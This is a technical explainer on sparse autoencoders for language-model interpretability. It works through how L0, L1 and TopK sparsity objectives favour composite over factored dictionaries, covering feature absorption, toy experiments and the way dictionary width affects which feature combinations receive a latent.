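# Composite and factored dictionaries in sparse autoencoders: what sparsity and description length charge for each

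## Two dictionaries that describe the same activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, into parts that a person can interpret. It learns a long list of candidate parts and rewrites each snapshot of the larger network's activity as a sum of a few of them. Sparse autoencoders are one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network performs.

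More than one such list can often describe the same activity. Suppose a network represents a red triangle by adding something for "red" to something for "triangle". An autoencoder can learn those two parts separately or learn a single part for "red triangle". Both lists describe red triangles correctly, and which one the autoencoder learns depends largely on how the training objective penalizes the parts in use.

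### Activations as sums of directions

For every token (a word or a piece of one) that a language model processes, each layer produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. This vector can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Trying to interpret it one neuron, or number, at a time mostly fails. For example, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a single neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

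They looked for directions in the space instead, on the assumption that an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $b$ is a constant offset, each $d_i$ is a unit vector in the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is the feature's magnitude, or how strongly it is present in that input. Features add, so an input with two properties gives a vector that contains both directions, each scaled by its magnitude.

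This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it may not hold for every property. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that language models arrange days and months in a circle, which one direction with one magnitude may not describe. For properties such as colour and shape in a toy example, the sum is a reasonable description.

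A network can have more feature directions than dimensions, so that some of the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons and fitted lists of between 512 and 131,072 directions to it. When there are more directions than dimensions, many different sums of directions can equal the same vector, so choosing among them requires a criterion other than accuracy. The usual criterion is sparsity, a preference for sums with few terms.

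### The autoencoder and its two costs

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the original vector:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ produces the zeros. In the simplest design it is a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of $f(x)$ is the magnitude of one latent on the input $x$, and the latent is active when that magnitude is above zero. Each latent also has a fixed direction, which is one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder multiplies this direction by the magnitude and adds the result to the reconstruction. Together, these directions are the dictionary. Its width, $D$, is the number of latents, which researchers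 choose before training.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, reserve "latent" for what the autoencoder learns and "feature" for a property that the model computes from its input. The distinction is useful because red can be a feature of the data even if no latent in a particular dictionary represents it.

Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

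$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. $S$ measures how far the list of magnitudes is from sparse, and the coefficient $\lambda$ weights $S$ against the error. The two standard choices for $S$ are L0, the number of active latents, and L1, the sum of their magnitudes. People usually report L0 as an average over inputs. If an input activates two latents, at magnitudes 3 and 0.5, its L0 is 2 and its L1 is 3.5.

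### Three ways to impose sparsity

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders with an L1 penalty. L0, the number of active latents, is closer to what people mean by sparsity, but it is awkward to train on. If a latent's magnitude falls from 0.8 to 0.7, L0 stays the same, so it gives no signal about which way to adjust the network. L1 falls by 0.1, which gives training a direction to follow.

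L1 penalizes large magnitudes as well as active latents, so training can reduce the penalty by shrinking magnitudes below their accurate values, at the expense of some reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Jumping Ahead* that halving every magnitude and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves L1 without changing the reconstruction or which latents are active. Repeating this would bring the penalty as close to zero as one likes. The usual remedy is to hold every decoder direction at length one throughout training. Another is to multiply each magnitude by the length of its direction before summing. The unit length matters for any comparison between dictionaries, because without it a dictionary's L1 could be almost any number.

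A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) keep the $k$ largest latents on each input, set the rest to zero, and train on reconstruction error, with an auxiliary term to revive latents that have stopped activating. The researcher therefore sets L0 directly, and every input gets the same number of active latents, whether it is simple or complicated.

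Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise the number of active latents directly, by adding $\lambda$ times L0 to the loss. In their design, JumpReLU, each latent has its own learned threshold. The encoder sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Because L0 has zero gradient almost everywhere, they estimate how the average loss over many inputs would change if a threshold moved slightly, using the inputs whose values fall close to that threshold. The number of active latents can vary from one token to the next.

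Both TopK and JumpReLU are in current use. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses TopK autoencoders with $k = 50$ for Llama and Qwen models, and a JumpReLU autoencoder with a target L0 of 50 for Gemma. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, trained on a Qwen3 model with targets of 80 and 160 active latents. A typical dictionary therefore has thousands of latents, with well under 2% active at a time.

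None of the three designs penalizes $D$, because a latent that is inactive on an input adds nothing to the loss on that input.

### Three colours and three shapes

Leask and colleagues use a network that represents coloured shapes to illustrate the choice between dictionaries. Each input has one of three colours (red, green, blue) and one of three shapes (circle, square, triangle).

For three colours and three shapes, a factored dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A red triangle activates two of them, "red" and "triangle". A composite dictionary has nine latents, one for each colour-shape combination, and a red triangle activates only the latent for red triangles.

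To see that both reconstruct the data, write $c$ for the network's "red" direction and $s$ for its "triangle" direction, each of length one, and suppose that both properties are present at magnitude 1. Apart from the offset, the activation vector is $c + s$. The factored dictionary contains $c$ and $s$ and adds them. The composite dictionary contains the single direction

$$d = \frac{c + s}{\|c + s\|}$$

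which is the same sum rescaled to length one, and its latent takes the magnitude $\|c + s\|$ to undo the rescaling. The outputs are identical, and the reconstruction error is zero in both cases.

The two dictionaries fit the activations equally well only because the two magnitudes stay in a fixed ratio. If some inputs were faintly red but strongly triangular, and others the reverse, their vectors would point in different directions within the plane that contains $c$ and $s$. A single composite direction could not reconstruct them all exactly, but the factored dictionary could by changing its two magnitudes.

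If each of the two properties has $n$ values instead of three, the factored dictionary needs $2n$ latents and the composite one needs $n^2$. Both need four when $n = 2$, but they need 20 and 100 when $n = 10$, and 200 and 10,000 when $n = 100$. Adding properties widens the gap faster than adding values. With $m$ properties of $n$ values each, the factored dictionary needs $mn$ latents and the composite one needs $n^m$, so four properties of ten values take 40 and 10,000. However, the composite dictionary has only one active latent per input, compared with $m$ for the factored dictionary.

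The extreme case of the composite strategy is an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active latent. Gao and colleagues note that it could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every point in the space. They call it "completely structure-less and uninteresting", even though it would have the best possible sparsity and reconstruction.

### What each code makes easy to read out

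The contrast is older than sparse autoencoders. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, define a local representation as one that uses one computing element for each entity. Olah (2023), in an informal note also titled *Distributed Representations*, discusses coloured shapes that Thorpe used in 1989 to illustrate different neural codes. Thorpe's local code has one neuron for every colour-shape pair, as in the composite dictionary. Thorpe's semi-local code, which Olah calls compositional, has separate neurons for colours and for shapes, as in the factored dictionary. The neurons in these examples are either on or off.

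Olah compares the codes by what a later neuron could select from them with a linear readout, which takes a weighted sum and checks it against a threshold. The local code makes this selection extremely flexible. A later neuron can respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles, because each of the four combinations has its own neuron and therefore its own weight.

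The compositional code cannot support that selection. A black circle scores $w_{\text{black}} + w_{\text{circle}}$ and a white triangle scores $w_{\text{white}} + w_{\text{triangle}}$, so together they score the sum of all four weights. A black triangle and a white circle together score the same sum. Both wanted objects therefore cannot be above the threshold while both unwanted ones are below it, because the wanted pair would then have a higher total.

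The local code can also represent several objects at once without ambiguity. A red circle next to a blue square activates a pair of neurons that no other pair of objects would activate. In the compositional code, that scene and a blue circle next to a red square both activate "red", "blue", "circle" and "square".

The compositional code gives direct access to the properties. A later neuron can detect red by reading one unit, whereas in the local code it would have to add up the $n$ units for red things. A combination that never occurred in the data still has a representation, because its parts do. A person trying to understand the code has to learn about $2n$ units instead of $n^2$, which is why Olah regards compositional representations as extremely favourable for interpretability.

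Olah's note observes that a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers fit to a network's activations, would easily detect "red" in the local code by adding up the red units. Yet Olah doubts that such a network should count as having a "red" feature. This makes the codes harder to tell apart from outside, because a probe can detect a property that is not one of the network's units.

A network may build its activations compositionally, adding "red" to "triangle" each time it represents a red triangle. An autoencoder may still describe those activations with a local code, in which each color-shape pair has its own latent.

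### Why the price of sparsity decides

Since both dictionaries reconstruct the coloured shapes without error, the reconstruction term cannot distinguish them. The activations may not distinguish them either. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) trains small autoencoders on data based on Olah's colour-shape pairs, with two sets of two features. A commenter objected that the autoencoder receives only points in a plane, with no information about which axes the experimenters had in mind. For the dataset in which paired features always had equal magnitudes, one co-author conceded a related criticism, that the "true" features were not the ones the team had intended. When a colour and the shape it appears with always have equal magnitudes, the pair is arguably the natural unit.

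*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, stresses that the common objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which is different from recovering a specified underlying structure. The sparsity setting can greatly affect that recovery. In one synthetic experiment cited in the survey, with 128 known features, TopK autoencoders recovered 98.4% of the features at $k = 20$ and 23.4% at $k = 50$.

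On the coloured shapes, a penalty on L0 favours the composite dictionary, which uses one active latent where the factored dictionary uses two. An L1 penalty also favours it, but by a smaller proportion. TopK limits the number of active latents instead of penalising them. At $k = 1$, only the composite dictionary can reconstruct a red triangle. At $k = 2$, both dictionaries reconstruct this toy data equally well, but real activations contain many other features, and using one latent for two features leaves another latent available for a third.

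None of these objectives penalizes the three extra directions in the composite dictionary, as long as the chosen width has room for them. A description-length measure would penalize them if it counted the bits needed to send the dictionary. All three objectives can therefore push an autoencoder towards a latent for "red triangle", even when the network itself only represents a red triangle as the sum of a red direction and a triangle direction.

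## What L0 and L1 charge for two features that occur together

Every input in the coloured-shapes example has both a colour and a shape, so a composite dictionary doesn't need a latent for "red" alone. Most features of text can also occur separately. A token can be inside a quotation, a legal document, or both, and a dictionary has to reconstruct all three cases. How much a composite latent reduces the sparsity penalty depends on how often the two features occur together and, under some objectives, on how strongly each one is present.

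### From two latents to three

Two features, A and B, have directions $v_A$ and $v_B$. For now, we assume each is either absent or present at magnitude 1. Feature A is present on a share $p_A$ of inputs, B on a share $p_B$, and both on a share $p_{AB}$. If we ignore other features, the activation is one of four vectors: zero, $v_A$, $v_B$ or $v_A + v_B$.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, compare two dictionaries for this data. One has a latent for A and a latent for B, and both are active when both features are present. Its expected L0 is

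$$p_A + p_B$$

The other has three latents, "A only", "B only" and "A and B", of which at most one is active at a time. The "A only" latent is active on a share $p_A - p_{AB}$ of inputs, and "B only" on a share $p_B - p_{AB}$, so the expected L0 is

$$(p_A - p_{AB}) + (p_B - p_{AB}) + p_{AB} = p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$$

This is just the share of inputs on which at least one of the features is present. Both dictionaries reconstruct all four vectors exactly. The three-latent dictionary therefore has the lower L0 whenever the two features ever occur together, and the saving is exactly $p_{AB}$. (The same split does not always save bits, as Ayonrinde and colleagues also show.)

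Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, they occur together on 1% of inputs, and the split lowers their expected L0 from 0.20 to 0.19. If they occur together on 8%, it falls to 0.12. If they always occur together, it falls by half to 0.10, the largest proportional reduction possible for any pair.

The L0 saved by merging two features depends on how often they occur together, not on how strongly they are correlated. Two independent features each present on 30% of inputs coincide on 9% of them, while two perfectly correlated features each present on 2% of inputs coincide on 2%. Merging the independent pair therefore saves more than four times as much L0. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) makes the same point about colours and shapes, which there is an incentive to merge even when the model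 treats them as independent.

The formula also covers the case where one feature implies the other. If A is "punctuation" and B is "comma", then $p_{AB} = p_B$, because every comma is a punctuation mark, and the "B only" latent would never be active. The dictionary then needs only two latents, "punctuation other than commas" and "comma", and the direction of the second contains both features. Expected L0 falls from $p_A + p_B$ to $p_A$ without an extra latent. This is usually called feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one. Bussmann and colleagues reproduced it on synthetic data with a tree of parent and child features, using an ordinary sparse autoencoder with exactly as many latents as features. The parent's latent stopped activating whenever one of its children was present.

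There is no saving unless the encoder keeps the single-feature latents silent when the composite is active. If all three were active on joint inputs, L0 would go up. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, an early argument that sparsity favours common combinations, notes that the encoder would need inhibitory weights for this. A reply under the post shows that a plain ReLU encoder can supply them. With orthogonal directions, and $a$ and $b$ for the magnitudes of the two features, the three latents compute

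$$\text{ReLU}(a - b), \qquad \text{ReLU}(b - a), \qquad \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

These are 1, 0 and 0 when only A is present, and 0, 0 and 1 when both are present. So the encoder can produce the code with the lower penalty when features are simply on or off.

### How the L1 saving depends on the angle

L0 ignores how strongly a latent is active. L1 does not, so the geometry of the two directions matters. Let A and B be present at magnitudes $a$ and $b$, with an angle $\theta$ between their unit-length directions. The factored dictionary pays $a + b$. A composite latent that points along the sum pays the length of the sum:

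$$\|a v_A + b v_B\| = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\cos\theta}$$

By the triangle inequality, this is at most $a + b$, with equality only when the directions are parallel. If the magnitudes are equal, it is $2a\cos(\theta/2)$.

| Angle between the directions | Factored L1 | Composite L1 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | $2a$ | $2a$ | none |
| 60° | $2a$ | $1.73a$ | 13% |
| 90° | $2a$ | $1.41a$ | 29% |
| 120° | $2a$ | $a$ | 50% |
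| 180° | $2a$ | 0 | 100% |

The last row is a degenerate case because two equal and opposite features cancel, leaving nothing to reconstruct. The 90° row is the most useful in practice, since unrelated directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions tend to be nearly orthogonal. The L0 saving on the same input is 50% at any angle.

Merging two features into a composite reduces L1 by a smaller percentage when their magnitudes are unequal. Orthogonal features with magnitudes 3 and 1 have an L1 of 4 separately and 3.16 as a composite, a reduction of 21%. At a ratio of ten to one, the reduction is about 9%, because the weaker feature accounts for little of the separate L1. Merging more features gives a larger reduction. The L1 of $m$ orthogonal features of equal magnitude $a$ is $ma$ separately and $\sqrt{m}\,a$ as a composite, so merging four of them halves it.

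These are savings on inputs where both features are present. Averaged over all inputs, the three-latent split saves

$$p_{AB}\left(a + b - \|a v_A + b v_B\|\right)$$

which is about $0.59\,p_{AB}$ for orthogonal features at magnitude 1. L1 therefore also favours frequent pairs, but a rare pair with large magnitudes can save as much as a common faint one.

This comparison assumes accurate magnitudes, but an L1 penalty shrinks them, which narrows the gap without closing it. If the accurate magnitude of a latent is $m$, the value that minimises squared error plus $\lambda$ times magnitude is $m - \lambda/2$, and the loss at that value is $\lambda m - \lambda^2/4$. For two equal, orthogonal features, the factored dictionary incurs that loss twice with $m = a$, and the composite dictionary incurs it once with $m = \sqrt{2}\,a$. At $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the total is 1.5 for the factored dictionary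 and about 1.16 for the composite.

The composite keeps its advantage as $\lambda$ grows. Once $\lambda$ reaches $2a$, the factored latents shrink to zero and the factored dictionary no longer represents either feature. The composite latent stays active until $\lambda$ reaches about $2.83a$, so it can still represent a pair of features that are too weak to represent separately.

### Why a fixed number of active latents has the same effect

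When L0 is fixed at $k$, as in a TopK autoencoder, a composite cannot lower L0, but it can free one of the $k$ places for another latent.

Suppose $k = 2$ and an input contains three orthogonal features: A and B at magnitude 1 and C at magnitude 0.5. The factored dictionary uses its two active latents for A and B and leaves out C, so its squared error is 0.25. A dictionary with a latent for "A and B" represents the pair with one active latent and C with the other. Its error is zero, so the reconstruction term alone favours the composite.

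In general, when the factored dictionary would have kept both A and B, the composite's gain is the squared magnitude of the strongest feature the factored dictionary left out. The incentive therefore depends on how tight the budget is. If an input contains $k$ features or fewer, the factored dictionary already represents all of them and the composite gains nothing.

A composite is also more likely to be selected than its component features. Two orthogonal features at magnitude 0.6 would both rank below features at 0.8, but their composite would rank above them because its magnitude is 0.85.

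BatchTopK, a variant that Bussmann and colleagues use in their language-model experiments, shares the budget across a batch of inputs and keeps the largest magnitudes in the whole batch. A composite that frees a place on an input with few features therefore still helps, as long as another input in the batch can use that place for a latent it lacks.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that autoencoders mix correlated features when L0 is too low, which fits this account, and argues that L0 is too low in most of the autoencoders in use. It also finds mixing when L0 is too high. A shortage of active latents can't explain the mixing in that case, so the incentive described here is at most one of the causes.

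Evidence from trained BatchTopK autoencoders is similarly mixed. Levinson (2026, *MetaSAEs*) trained one with 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64 on GPT-2 large, then trained another with a penalty on latents whose directions a small second autoencoder could rebuild from shared parts. At the same L0, the penalty raised the reconstruction loss by 9.3%. If composites free up places for other latents, discouraging them should make reconstruction worse, but almost any extra constraint would probably do that too.

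Some of the blended latents in Levinson's examples are ambiguous between alternatives rather than conjunctions, and the co-occurrence argument does not explain them. One responds to the word "too" both when it means "excessively" and when it means "also". A single occurrence normally has only one of these senses, so $p_{AB}$ is close to zero and merging them would save almost no L0.

### When the two magnitudes vary independently

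So far the two magnitudes have stayed in a fixed ratio, so one direction can reconstruct every joint input. Now suppose A and B are both present, their directions are orthogonal, and their magnitudes $a$ and $b$ vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

The best single direction for this data lies halfway between the two features. A composite latent along it reconstructs the part of the activation that the two magnitudes have in common and misses their difference. The squared error on an input is $(a - b)^2/2$, so on average

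$$\frac{E[(a-b)^2]}{2} = \frac{1}{12}, \qquad E[a^2 + b^2] = \frac{2}{3}$$

The composite alone therefore leaves one eighth of the squared signal unexplained. Uniform magnitudes starting at zero are a fairly harsh test because they include many inputs on which one feature is barely present. If the magnitudes range from 0.5 to 1 instead, the unexplained share is under 2%.

To reconstruct every input exactly, a dictionary has to use two latents on nearly all of them. It can use "A" and "B", or the composite for the shared part and a single-feature latent for the rest of the stronger feature. L0 is 2 either way, so the composite no longer lowers it.

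The L1 saving has not. If A is the stronger feature, the second option writes the activation as

$$a v_A + b v_B = b\,(v_A + v_B) + (a - b)\,v_A$$

The composite latent has magnitude $\sqrt{2}\,b$, because $v_A + v_B$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, and the latent for A has the remaining $a - b$. The L1 is therefore $a + 0.41b$. When the two magnitudes are independent and uniform, the larger, $a$, averages 2/3 and the smaller, $b$, averages 1/3, so the mean L1 is about 0.80, compared with 1 for the factored dictionary.

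| Magnitudes | Latents used | L0 | Mean L1 | Signal unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | A and B | 2 | 1.00 | none |
| Tied | Composite alone | 1 | 0.71 | none |
| Independent | A and B | 2 | 1.00 | none |
| Independent | Composite alone | 1 | 0.71 | 12.5% |
| Independent | Composite and the stronger feature | 2 | 0.80 | none |

No dictionary of unit-length directions could bring the mean L1 below the mean length of the activation, which is about 0.77. A single composite halfway between the features lowers the mean L1 about five sixths of the way from 1 to that limit. Till suggests that varying proportions might lead an autoencoder to learn several composites at different angles. With these numbers, the additional composites would lower the mean L1 by at most about another 0.04 in total.

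The L0 result assumes exact reconstruction, but a trained autoencoder always leaves some error. The two magnitudes are within 0.2 of each other on 36% of inputs, and on those the composite alone leaves a squared error of at most 0.02. If errors of that size are acceptable, the autoencoder can use one latent where the factored dictionary would use two, so some of the L0 incentive for the composite remains.

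The other qualification is that a standard one-layer encoder could only approximate the code with the lower L1 penalty, with some reconstruction error. In that code, the composite's magnitude has to follow the smaller of $a$ and $b$. A ReLU applied to a weighted sum cannot compute this minimum, because its output is a convex function of its inputs and the minimum of two numbers is not. The figure of 0.80 therefore assumes an ideal encoder.

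### Composites in a two-dimensional toy model

Anders and colleagues ran experiments on both cases. Their inputs combine one of two "colours" with one of two "shapes", with all four pairs equally common, and a small network compresses these inputs into two dimensions. It stores the two colours as opposite directions along one axis and the two shapes as opposite directions along the other. The team then trained sparse autoencoders on these two-dimensional activations, with an L1 penalty and unit-length decoder directions.

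With tied magnitudes, the autoencoders mostly learned directions between the axes, which correspond to colour-shape pairs. Only one of five training runs at one setting found any of the original features. With independent magnitudes, the autoencoders learned the pairs even more cleanly, at almost every learning rate and penalty tried. This surprised the researchers, because the pairs are less prominent in that data.

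Unlike in the general case above, the opposite directions let four latents along the diagonals reconstruct every activation exactly, without any single-feature latents. Suppose colour 1 is strong and shape 1 is weak. The latents for "colour 1 and shape 1" and "colour 1 and shape 2" are both active, even though shape 2 is absent. Shape 2 points the opposite way from shape 1, so the second latent's shape 2 component cancels part of the first latent's shape 1 component and leaves the right amount of shape 1. A ReLU encoder can compute this code exactly.

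For magnitudes $a$ and $b$, the diagonal code's L1 is $\sqrt{2}$ times the larger magnitude. This L1 averages about 0.94, compared with 1 for the factored code. Both codes use two latents, so the diagonal dictionary lowers L1 by about 6% and leaves L0 unchanged. When the magnitudes are tied, it lowers L1 by the full 29% and halves L0.

The L1 penalty therefore favours composites in both experiments, which matches what the team found. It does not explain why the composites were cleaner in the experiment where they reduced the penalty less.

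A commenter on the post argued that the natural axes of both datasets were the diagonals, 45 degrees from the axes the team had in mind, and that using the diagonals gave a smaller total activation. The commenter described the diagonals as the principal components, the directions along which data varies most.

When the magnitudes are tied, the conclusion is hard to dispute because every activation lies on a diagonal. The co-author who conceded the criticism of that dataset also doubted, in the same reply, that two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the problem. When the magnitudes are independent, the reader's explanation needs a correction. The activations then fill a square evenly, with the same variance in every direction, so the principal components do not single out the diagonals. The L1 penalty does, because the longest activations point towards the corners.

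Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 75% of the inputs contained only one feature. The autoencoders found the original features more often, but not reliably. L1 cannot account for the composites that remained. If single features also have magnitudes between 0 and 1, the average L1 penalty for a single feature is 0.5 when it has its own latent and about 0.71 when two diagonal latents represent it. Over the whole dataset, with independent magnitudes, the average penalty is 0.63 for the factored dictionary and 0.77 for the diagonal one. The factored dictionary has the lower average penalty when more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature.

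Training that stops short of the best solution is a more likely cause. Another commenter had noticed that many runs on the tied data missed even the exact diagonals, which would have minimised the loss. The post also compares the lowest-loss runs at each setting. Some of these found the original features when the data included single-feature inputs, but none did when it lacked them, which is the kind of difference L1 would produce. This toy model is good evidence that autoencoders can learn composites when L1 favours them, but a composite in one of its runs doesn't prove that L1 favoured it.

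### Who predicted composites, and on what grounds

Leask and colleagues describe a prediction from earlier work that sparsity would favour composed latents even for independent features. Bussmann and colleagues extend this incentive to explicit limits such as TopK. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) restricts it to factors that "co-occur frequently". This matches the L0 formula, in which a composed latent lowers expected L0 by the probability that the two features occur together.

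All three cite *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) as a source for it. That paper does predict that combination features will proliferate, but for a different reason. It is about how a network might represent relations, which simple addition cannot do. If a network adds a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector, the result is the same whether the duck is sitting on the capybara or the capybara on the duck.

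A network could preserve the difference by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, then compressing the resulting table back to the original number of dimensions. If each vector is a sum of features from a list of $m$, the result is a sum over pairs of features, with a separate direction for each ordered pair. A list of 1,000 features then gives up to a million directions. Wattenberg and Viégas speculate that networks might do this.

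In that case the combinations would be in the activations before anyone trained an autoencoder. A latent for one of them would accurately describe the network, whereas a composite that exists only because it lowers L0 or L1 combines two features that the network represents separately. Both accounts could produce the same interpretable latents. Wattenberg and Viégas point to the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, which has one latent for prepositions in scientific contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no general latent for English prepositions.

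The directions of such latents could help distinguish the two accounts. A composite that merges two additive features lies in the plane spanned by their directions, as $v_A + v_B$ does, but a direction that comes from multiplying and compressing need not. If a latent for "prepositions in scientific text" were close to a weighted sum of a preposition direction and a scientific-text direction, that would be evidence for the sparsity explanation.

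## Which combinations receive a latent at a given dictionary size

The three-latent split lowers L0 and L1 for any two features that ever occur together, but it needs one more latent than the factored dictionary. In a dictionary of fixed width, that latent takes a slot that another feature could have used. Even very wide dictionaries seem to leave many of a language model's features without a latent, so another feature could nearly always use the slot.

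### A common pair and a rare feature

Till's post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* makes this argument with three features and three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together in roughly fixed proportions, while feature 3 is rare. A researcher would want one latent for each feature, but training may use all three latents for features 1 and 2, as in the three-latent split. Feature 3 then has no latent, not even as part of a combination, and someone reading the dictionary couldn't tell that the network represents it.

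Leaving out feature 3 increases the reconstruction error on every input that contains it. Till argues that the gain in sparsity can outweigh this error if feature 3 is rare enough and the L1 penalty is high enough. A lower penalty might bring feature 3 back, but it would make the codes less sparse and the dictionary harder to read, and Till doubts that any setting avoids both problems. A fourth latent might not help, because if the proportions of features 1 and 2 vary, it could represent a second composite of them.

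Anders and colleagues built their toy model to test whether autoencoders learn combinations, but all its features were equally common, so it could not show a rare feature losing its latent. Till pointed this out in a comment under their post. We can still calculate from the loss how rare a feature must be to lose its latent.

### What a slot is worth

Following Dorrell (2026), *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, let the loss be the squared error plus $2\lambda$ times L1. The factor of 2 only simplifies the algebra. A latent whose accurate magnitude is $m$ then shrinks to $m - \lambda$, and the loss is $2\lambda m - \lambda^2$. A feature with no latent adds its full squared magnitude, $m^2$, to the loss.

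Suppose A, B and C are orthogonal features, A and B already have latents, and one slot is free. If the slot goes to C, the loss on each input that contains C falls from $c^2$ to $2\lambda c - \lambda^2$. The average saving is

$$p_C\,(c - \lambda)^2$$

If the slot goes to the pair instead, and A and B both have magnitude $a$ when they occur together, the loss on joint inputs falls from $2(2\lambda a - \lambda^2)$ to $2\sqrt{2}\,\lambda a - \lambda^2$. The average saving is

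$$p_{AB}\left[\,2\lambda a\,(2 - \sqrt{2}) - \lambda^2\,\right]$$

With $a = c = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, giving the slot to C saves $0.81\,p_C$, while giving it to the pair saves about $0.107\,p_{AB}$. The pair therefore gets the slot only if it is at least about 7.6 times as frequent as C. A composite for a pair that occurs on 1% of inputs displaces only features that occur on less than about 0.13% of inputs. For a pair that occurs on 8%, that threshold rises to about 1.1%.

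The difference is large because using the slot for C adds C to the reconstruction, which would otherwise omit it entirely. A composite would only reduce the L1 penalty on a pair that is already reconstructed almost in full.

The ratio depends heavily on $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | Saving per joint occurrence of A and B | Saving per occurrence of C | How many times as frequent the pair must be |
|---|---|---|---|
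| 0.02 | 0.023 | 0.960 | 42 |
| 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.903 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.107 | 0.810 | 7.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.194 | 0.640 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.309 | 0.360 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.250 | 0.74 |

For small $\lambda$, the ratio is roughly $0.85/\lambda$, so halving the penalty roughly doubles how common a pair must be. Above $\lambda \approx 0.43$, a pair is favored over a single feature of the same frequency.

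The required ratio depends on the size of $\lambda$ relative to the feature magnitudes. If every feature were ten times as strong and $\lambda$ stayed at 0.1, the ratio would be about 84. Dorrell estimates that $\lambda$ is about 2.3 for one autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small, so the row for 0.1 would apply to features with a magnitude of about 23 in that model.

Weak features lose their latents most easily. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a latent for a feature C of magnitude 0.3 saves only $0.04\,p_C$, so a latent for a pair of full-strength features saves more even when the pair is less than half as frequent. Till's example uses a rare feature, but a common, weak feature can lose its latent in the same way.

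The comparison is similar when the penalty is on L0. If each active latent adds $\mu$ to the loss, a slot for the pair reduces the loss by $\mu\,p_{AB}$ and a slot for C reduces it by $p_C(c^2 - \mu)$. At $c = 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the pair must be nine times as frequent as C to receive the slot.

This assumes that A and B keep their own latents. If B never occurs without A, absorption lowers the loss at any frequency without using an extra slot. If A and B hardly ever occur apart, one composite latent can reconstruct most of what two separate latents would, which frees a slot for another latent. Limited width therefore doesn't ensure a factored dictionary in either case.

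### Why narrow dictionaries stay closer to factored

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model the growth of a dictionary as a series of such allocations. In the simplest version, every feature is either absent or present at magnitude 1, and a latent for a feature of frequency $p$ lowers the loss by $p(1 - \lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the total penalty for an active latent. As the dictionary grows, features therefore receive latents in order of decreasing frequency. They assume that each latent corresponds to a single feature, so the model contains no composites.

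By the calculation above, a pair of features qualifies for a composite latent if it is at least 7.6 times as common as the next feature that would receive a latent. In a narrow dictionary, that next feature is still fairly common, so few pairs qualify. As the dictionary widens, the next feature becomes rarer and more pairs qualify.

As a rough example, suppose the feature of rank $r$ occurs on a fraction $0.2/r$ of inputs, all features are independent and of magnitude 1, and $\lambda = 0.1$ in the L1 calculation. The pair of features $i$ and $j$ should then get a latent once the dictionary has reached the feature of rank about $38 \times i \times j$. The first composite combines the two most common features and appears at about rank 76. A dictionary has about 43 composites (4% of its latents) when it has reached rank 1,000, and about 10,600 (nearly 10%) when it has reached rank 100,000.

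This calculation treats each pair separately and ignores combinations of three or more. Correlations between features would raise the counts, probably by a lot, while a slower decline in frequency with rank would lower them. Michaud and colleagues studied two autoencoders from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public set for its Gemma 2 models, and found that latents' firing frequencies fell roughly as a power law in rank, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. With an exponent of 0.7, the factor of 38 in the example becomes about 180.

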